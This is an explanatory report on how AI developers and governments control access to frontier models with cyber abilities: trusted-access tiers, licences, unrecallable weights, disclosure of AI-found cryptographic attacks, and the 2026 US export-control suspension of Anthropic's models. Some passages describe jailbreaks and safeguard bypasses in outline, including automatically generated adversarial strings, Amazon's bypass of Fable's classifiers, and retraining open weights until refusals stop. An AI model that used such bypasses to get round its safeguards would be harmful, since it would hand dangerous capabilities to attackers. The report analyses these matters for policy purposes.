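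Outside the restricted subjects, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on one benchmark of scientific work, and attributes the difference to the safeguards. But Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers cautiously, knowing that they would flag some harmless requests, and they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the earlier ones.

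OpenAI goes a step further and trains separate models for security work. It does so because refusals have two sources. One is a set of filters around the model, which OpenAI can switch off for an approved customer. The other is the model's own training, which makes it decline some requests even with the filters off. Both companies have tested how much each tier changes:

| Test | No special access | Entry tier | Higher tier |
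|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: share of advanced security requests completed | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| Anthropic: multistage cyber operations completed | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol produced the first two figures and GPT-5.6-Cyber the third, so nearly all of the difference on these requests came from using the specially trained model rather than from removing the filters. Anthropic used Opus 5.5 throughout and changed only the safeguards. Without special access, its classifiers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. They interrupted 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. The two tests use different tasks, so they cannot show which company is stricter.

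### Price, region and usage limits

A developer can make a model public and still exclude many people. When Google opened Gemini 4 Argon in October, only Pro and Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

The cost of access depends on the price per token. At list prices, a security team that used Mythos Preview to read 10 million tokens of code and write 1 million tokens of analysis would have paid $375 in April 2026. The same work costs $120 with Mythos 5.2 and $30 with Argon at its introductory price, which is due to double. Most small teams still can't afford large searches. OpenAI's work on 948 potential flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system cost $1.2 million, almost $1,300 per potential flaw, according to TechCrunch figures cited in The Vanguard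 USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

Some developers also restrict access by location. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies that are majority-owned by firms from countries it does not serve. Some developers put regional limits in the licences of downloadable models. Meta's terms for Llama 4, for example, did not grant rights to individuals or companies based in the European Union.

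Developers also limit how many requests a customer can send in a given period, mainly to share out computing power. These limits can also make attacks harder. In the earlier example of a 20-step attack, limiting the attacker to ten attempts instead of 100 would cut the chance of at least one success from 69% to 11%. The protection disappears if the attacker can open ten accounts, which is another reason for identity checks.

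### What happens when someone breaks a licence

A model licence sets out the developer's private legal terms for using a model or its weights. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence that DeepSeek chose for R1, impose almost no conditions. Anyone can use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. The owner can sue someone who removes the notice, but using the model to commit a crime, such as attacking a hospital, does not break the licence.

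Community licences look similar but limit who can use the model or for what. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to ask for permission. Anyone who breaks the terms can lose the right to use the model and must then delete it. The limit on large companies is fairly easy to enforce, because Meta knows who they are and they have a lot to lose in court.

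The limits on use are much harder to enforce. Meta's policy prohibited military uses, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool from an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not switch off the researchers' copy, and a lawsuit would have had little chance of success.

Responsible-use licences focus on restricting harmful uses. The BigScience research project released its BLOOM language model under such a licence in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion used another. People who pass on the model have to pass on the restrictions too. Under Stable Diffusion's licence, the developer reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it had no technical means of reaching a copy on someone's own computer. These terms may influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but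 criminals can ignore them.

Courts have not clearly established whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the developer has to rely on contract law, and someone who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to a contract.

The terms of service for closed models usually forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. Developers can enforce these terms without going to court by cutting off access. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude after deciding that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, but still allowed access for benchmarking and safety tests. A customer who is cut off keeps the answers it has already collected, and can return under another name or through a reseller. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has seen more attempts to distil its models, despite the ban in its terms.

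### Why nobody can recall released weights

Downloaded weights are an ordinary computer file that works without an internet connection. The file does not send the developer any information about where it is or who is using it. If the developer adds an expiry date to the program that runs the model, users can run the weights with a different program. They can keep using an old version after the developer publishes a safer one, and they can further train a model that refuses harmful requests until it stops refusing.

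Deleting a model's download page has little effect once people have copies of the weights. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, then realised that they had missed a required test for toxic output. They removed the model within about a day, but people had already downloaded it and posted copies elsewhere. To recall a model, the developer would have to find and delete every copy, because people can make unlimited new copies from any that remain.

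Other companies keep some control after a developer releases a model's weights. Websites can refuse to host the weights, and cloud providers can close the accounts of customers who misuse the model. These measures matter most for very large models, because few people own the hardware to run them. Such measures can reduce the number of users but cannot restore the developer's control. A developer can keep that control for longer by delaying the release of the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

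### Do the rules favour large organisations?

Some critics complain that restricted access gives the best tools to companies that already have the most resources. Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's most valuable companies. Anthropic's criterion made this likely, since software that could expose 100 million people usually belongs to a large organisation. When Anthropic announced the June expansion, which brought the project to around 200 members, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing had admitted about one in a thousand of them.

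Starting with widely used software makes sense because if Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small businesses that could never have run the model themselves. But these repairs do not help with software that a small organisation wrote for its own use, or with mistakes in how it set up its network.

Critics also object that ordinary defenders get weaker tools than the people attacking them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers told TechCrunch the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

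The developers' own figures partly support them. At the entry tiers, only 2% and 8% of the tasks in the two tests were completed. OpenAI's Blue tier also reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the tier alone does not reduce them on the newer GPT-6.2 models. A Blue user whose employer has Red approval can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, but an independent researcher with Blue access cannot.

Those tests consist largely of attack techniques, so they understate how useful the entry tiers are. Defenders also review code, write patches and sort through alerts, and Anthropic allows these tasks even on its public models. But defence and attack overlap, since writing an exploit is often the surest way to confirm that a flaw is dangerous. In an example from OpenAI's onboarding guide, the model declines to write an exploit but offers a program that checks for the flaw. That is enough for a company that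 only needs to know whether its systems are vulnerable, but not for a researcher who has to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious.

Defenders can download open-weight models too, so any defender who can run GLM-5.3 has at least the same tool as an attacker who relies on it. But a small organisation may lack the hardware, or someone with the time to set it up. Defenders also remain at a disadvantage against an attacker who gets unrestricted access to a leading closed model through theft or a false identity.

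The developers say they are widening access as quickly as they safely can. OpenAI wants to use objective criteria and identity checks to admit legitimate users of all sizes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). In April it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's Defense Access programme is far more open than Glasswing was. Individual researchers and customers with ordinary Pro subscriptions can apply, according to Anthropic's help page, and every tier now includes Mythos 5.2. The company says it expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and it has an appeals process.

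Developers also give people a model's results without giving them the unrestricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source software and the addition of Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Claude Enterprise customers can now use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. In October Anthropic (2026) launched free, regular scans for open-source projects. OpenAI also scans open-source software for free and has announced a $1 billion initiative for defenders of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water.

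Scanning works well for a maintainer who wants to know what is wrong with a program, but it is less useful to someone investigating an attack in progress, who needs to ask new questions as the evidence changes. The developer also decides which tasks the product supports. The objection is therefore weaker than it was in April, when roughly 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, but it still applies to independent researchers whose work involves writing exploits. Approval rates and waiting times for applicants of different sizes would show how much of the disadvantage remains.

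## When discovery and release happen together

Anthropic and OpenAI can run trusted-access programmes because each has its model for a period before anyone else does. Some advances come with no such period, because other people can use or start copying them as soon as they hear of them.

Discovery and release can happen together when a developer publishes everything at once, when someone publishes a technique that works on existing models, when users find an ability that a model's makers missed, or when a demonstration shows rivals what to try. Discoverers can usually keep a finding private for a while, so releasing it immediately is often a choice. But a company cannot control access to an ability it does not know its released model has.

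### Publishing the method and the weights together

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights and test results, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek had given a base model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and had rewarded correct answers. A preliminary version trained almost entirely this way improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. R1 itself scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. The paper also described two methods that had failed, so other developers could avoid spending months on them.

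Other people built on R1 almost immediately, and DeepSeek had no way to stop them. Four days later, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that they had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for less than $30 of computing. In February the search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions DeepSeek's version avoided.

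DeepSeek controlled the diffusion of R1 until it released the model on 20 January. It could have sold access to R1 and kept the weights, or published the weights without the method. It withheld its training data and code, which made an exact reproduction harder, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project to recreate them. But nobody needs the training data to run the finished model.

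### A technique for models people already have

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described a way to improve a model's answers without changing the model. The user includes a few problems with step-by-step solutions in the prompt. The model then tends to write out its own steps before answering. With eight such examples, a GPT-3 model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 46.9%.

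The researchers worked at Google, and GPT-3 belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI's customers therefore got a model three times as good at these problems without OpenAI doing anything, and Google had no say in who those customers were. The technique did little for small models, so not everyone benefited.

Researchers who find a technique like this can delay publication, but a useful description of it is enough for others to use it. They can still warn the affected companies first, giving those companies time to prepare a partial defence. Before Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in 2023, they told several leading developers about their method, which automatically generates strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests. The developers could block the published strings, but anyone with the method could generate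 new ones.

### Abilities that users find first

In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found that its characters solved arithmetic problems better when asked to explain each step. Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting came out a year and a half later. OpenAI had not advertised the ability, but everyone with access to the model could already use it.

A better prompt is the simplest way to elicit an ability a model already has. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions, which raised one OpenAI model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%.

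Better tools can add as much. In OpenAI's 2024 review of results on a smaller version of the SWE-bench coding test, GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3%, depending on the software researchers had built around it. A developer that tested GPT-4 only with the weakest set-up would have concluded that it could solve almost none of the problems.

Post-training can also require little data and computing time. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on only 1,000 solved problems, for 26 minutes on 16 chips. They also made it continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped early. It then solved 17 of 30 AIME problems, up from 8. Google's Gemini had written the solutions, so some of the gain may have come from copying, but 1,000 examples are too few to teach much mathematics.

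*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such gains by the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. For most of the techniques it covers, that increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Leading developers were then increasing training computation four- or fivefold a year, so a typical technique matched at least a year of that growth. The gains applied to particular benchmarks, and they do not simply add up when several techniques are combined.

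Even a model's maker can nearly miss one of its abilities. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to attack AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key, using Mythos Preview. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how strong the full cipher is. The model's first replies were that any improvement was impossible. A researcher answered that models tend to think so and need a lot of prompting, and later suggested trying the seven-round version.

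Over the next three days the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, which in effect told the model to aim higher. None contained a cryptographic idea. The model found a new method, and after further work its attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, though still far from practical. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since April. With similar software and about $100,000 of computing, one of them could perhaps have found the attack first.

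A developer's tests before release therefore show the minimum that users may get a model to do. If users find something dangerous in a closed model, the developer can still step in, provided it notices or someone reports it. With an open-weight model, the developer can only warn the people at risk.

### Showing rivals that a thing is possible

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 but kept control of it. It published neither the weights nor the training recipe, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. But it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more thinking time. On AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

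| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of its reasoning model on its website | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba publishes the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and method | 130 |
| 31 January 2025 | Muennighoff and colleagues publish *s1*, with weights, data and code | 141 |

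It is hard to tell how much of this the announcement caused. DeepSeek had described the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it was already working in the right area and might have built a reasoning model that winter without the announcement. Records of when rivals moved staff and chips onto the problem would help settle this, but the companies have not published them.

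However, the announcement must have removed some doubt, because it showed rivals roughly what to try and what score to expect. That knowledge helps most when uncertainty is their main obstacle, and much less when they mainly lack chips.

Publishing a recipe helps followers more than announcing a result does. The first rival preview came ten weeks after o1, while the Berkeley group's model came four days after R1. This comparison overstates the recipe's advantage, because the Berkeley model was tiny and did only one kind of puzzle. Still, withholding details seems to slow rivals down. It cannot stop them from learning what is possible, since a company can hardly sell a product without revealing what it does.

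### Releasing results without the model

A developer can publish a model's discoveries without releasing the model. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts included a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

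OpenAI cannot restrict who uses these 722 results, but only its staff can use the model to produce more. Outsiders have to do much of the checking, which can take longer than discovery. Anthropic reports that its model took about a week to find the method for its AES attack, and that two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the method was right.

Ordinary mathematics has no obvious group to warn before publication, but cryptography does because it relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that OpenAI's release worried some of the world's leading cryptographers, who feared what further advances of this kind might uncover. A result can also weaken a cipher without its discoverer noticing.

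### Three cryptographic disclosures

On 3 December 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed its accord on AI controls. CNA (2026) reports that they repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The White House did not identify the discoveries. Two sets of results were public by then, and at least one more was not.

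Anthropic had published the first set in July, including the AES attack and an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signatures if anyone builds a large enough one. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that earlier reviewers had not exploited. For the smallest key size, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to attack.

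The second set consisted of four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers, depend on hard problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum method that solves some of these problems faster than any previously known method, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. Researchers who had reviewed the work told NPR that an attack would need at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic still became slightly less confident in structured lattices, and more confident in lattices without the extra structure.

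Very little is known about the unpublished work. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice result but would not name the companies.

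| Finding | Who heard first | Wait before publication | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | HAWK's designers, in June; US government and industry partners also got advance copies | Four to eight weeks | The full method and working code |
| Lattice attack | Several cryptographers, on 16 November; the US government also got drafts | Two weeks | Four papers |
| Discovery behind the NSA's warning | The US government; at least one other company received a briefing | Unpublished on 3 December | A warning without technical details |

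The HAWK disclosure was the easiest to handle because Anthropic knew whom to tell, and publishing the method endangered no one because nobody was using the scheme yet. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from the competition a day after publication, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

The lattice disclosure went less smoothly. Anthropic first shared the findings privately on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* reports that they were also presented that month at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that news of them leaked over the last weekend of November. That Sunday, an Anthropic engineer shared the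 website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break. He explained that the group was independent, but people had already begun to guess that a major cipher had been broken.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a draft, publicly reassured owners of the main cryptocurrencies before the papers came out. He later asked why Anthropic had left that to people like him. The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic could have said two days earlier that no deployed system was in danger, without revealing any of the mathematics.

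### How the comparison with software flaws helps

Security researchers customarily handle dangerous discoveries through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details once users have had a chance to install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. The procedure also works for flaws that AI finds. After an AI scan in October found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, the developers released patches before anyone announced the bug.

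Keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired works best when one maker can repair it quickly. Encryption is harder to fix because it is built into many programs and devices that need separate updates. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant encryption, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for most other systems, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Rivals have typically matched leading models within months. If they can match the model that made the secret discovery, one of them could find the same weakness years before the repairs are complete.

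The NSA and the companies therefore chose to warn people and withhold the details. This can work even though the recipients do not know what is wrong, because moving to the new standards is the remedy whichever older method is weak. Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption* reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, repeated the advice that night. The lattice result complicates the advice a little, since it concerns those same standards. The review group still recommends moving to the new standards, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and making each method easy to replace.

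But a warning also tells attackers that there is something to find. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had received a briefing and could not yet give all the details. When asked what was vulnerable, he told people to assume anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key methods, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*. His answer gives attackers a hint about where to look, but both were already known to be vulnerable to quantum computers, so he may have been giving general advice. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA's guidance still allows larger RSA keys as a stopgap. The agency would be unlikely to allow them if it knew of a practical attack on RSA at every key size.

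A case from 2008 suggests how long such a secret may last. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a flaw in the system that converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use. He told the main suppliers in secret, and they released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw a month later and asked other researchers not to speculate in public. One of them published a correct guess 13 days after the patches came out. A flaw in the mathematics of encryption should be much harder to guess, but today's attackers can use AI to look for it.

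Secrecy also hurts defenders, because they cannot judge how urgent the danger is. On the same day, the NSA called the threat "significant" and joined two other agencies in denying that it was immediate and widespread. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had argued in November that uncertainty about what AI can do to common ciphers could drive people away from sound ones. He wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. A list of failures would show which ciphers had survived a serious attempt, though it could also save attackers time.

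No disclosure schedule can protect messages that an adversary has already copied, either. A software patch protects a computer from the next attack, but new encryption protects only what people send after they adopt it. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If the undisclosed discovery eventually lets them read that data, keeping the discovery secret will only have delayed them.

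## How governments decide who gets access

The companies that told the US government about their cryptographic discoveries did so voluntarily. Governments can also restrict access against a developer's wishes. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all customers, including Americans.

### What each power can reach

A company needs an export licence before it sends controlled technology to a foreign person or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS rules cover technical information as well as goods. If a company in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India, called a "deemed export", even though the design never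 leaves the building.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things an export control on AI might cover: a model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model. Weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers of a closed model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. A control on outputs might cover working code for a cyberattack, while a control on use would cover every foreign customer, even for harmless requests such as help with a recipe.

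BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and normally stays secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, sometimes before publishing a broader rule. In August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia by letter that sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China needed a licence, and general controls on advanced AI chips followed in October.

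Chip controls slow developers who are trying to replicate frontier results. A follower that can buy only half as much computation has to wait several months longer to match a given result. The delay affects medical research as much as hacking, because both use the same chips. A developer can avoid part of the delay by renting chips abroad or distilling a leading model.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only on things with a physical chokepoint, such as goods that inspectors can trace by serial number. That is a good argument against controlling files, which people can copy endlessly. But a closed model also has a chokepoint, because every request goes through computers that the developer owns or rents.

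The European Union controls which models can enter its market. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 is far above that threshold, while Kimi K2.5, which scores almost as high on the ECI, is below it. The Commission can add models below the threshold for other reasons.

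China also controls entry to its market by requiring developers to register many public generative AI services with the authorities. A government can use this kind of power to keep a model out of its country, but not to make a foreign developer or government provide access to one.

### A control on weights that never took hold

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models whose training took at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since restricting a model's export achieves little when anyone can download an equally powerful one.

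On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind the rule. Commerce officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says only that the administration does not enforce it. Either way, a year later BIS had no working rule on when an AI model needed an export licence.

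### A voluntary review and a compulsory letter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review with three steps:

1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of cyber skills to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
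2. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. This restriction applies only to the order, and Commerce already had other powers.

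Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a separate licence before Anthropic transferred either model to any other country, or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

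Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by midnight. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and objected to recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

### The evidence behind the shutdown

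The government became concerned because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone who got past Fable's safeguards might be able to use Mythos's hacking skills, and Fable was open to the public worldwide. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

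David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the bypass could yield a working cyberweapon. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless gives the best argument for acting so quickly, that the government can stop the transfer first and settle the technical facts later. Officials can lift a mistaken suspension within weeks, but they cannot retrieve an exploit once a foreign intelligence service has it.

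Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that no developer could release a frontier model if a narrow bypass of this kind were enough to justify a recall.

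These tests undermine the claim that the outputs in Amazon's report were themselves a reason to restrict Fable. They are weaker evidence about how much further someone could have taken the technique, which a cautious official would most want to know. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to Mythos-level skills, and that CAISI's researchers, who tested the safeguards for the government, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the order.

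According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Outsiders have not been able to compare that evaluation with Anthropic's tests. The public evidence favours Anthropic but does not rule out that officials knew more.

Some observers suspected a different motive for the export order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures illegal and baseless, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling concerned the Pentagon, so it is only circumstantial evidence about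 the Commerce Department's reasons for the order.

### How access returned

In a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure, but most of its foreign partners still had to wait. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown had also weakened the cyber defences of US allies.

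Fable remained off even though it was the version with more safeguards. Officials could name each organisation that would use Mythos, but not everyone who would use Fable, which was meant for the public.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying it had limited the preview at the government's request and shared the participants' names with officials. It objected to making this permanent, arguing that the delay kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and partners abroad. The model became generally available 13 days later.

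Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after BIS reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company had also promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

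The letter got the government some of what it wanted, but Anthropic had already been working with federal testers for almost two years and might have agreed to much of it without a worldwide shutdown.

### The White House and the list of early users

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations got early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) relays the claim in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. It came from two unnamed people, who said the companies needed government approval for the partners in Glasswing and Daybreak under a federal programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

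Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can be free to refuse the review and still expect a letter like Anthropic's if it does. The June order lets a developer decline, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. It would be clearer how much freedom developers still have if a leading one declined the review, released a model with strong cyber skills and faced no retaliation.

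The choice of partners also caused trouble. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, and reports confusion about the scheme outside the administration. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding access company by company, without a law or any oversight. The government has a reason to take part in the selection, since it may know which power company or water supplier a foreign state is trying to attack. But if it doesn't publish criteria, a rejected company can't tell whether it failed a security test or lacked political connections.

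In October the government still had at least one role in this process, helping to review applicants for Anthropic's least restricted cyber access under the company's new verification scheme. Ordinary customers of either company do not need this approval.

### From the Accord to December

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. The Accord is voluntary, and its signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

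These commitments concern how a company supervises its models but do not settle who should get a model first or when the government may stop a release. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

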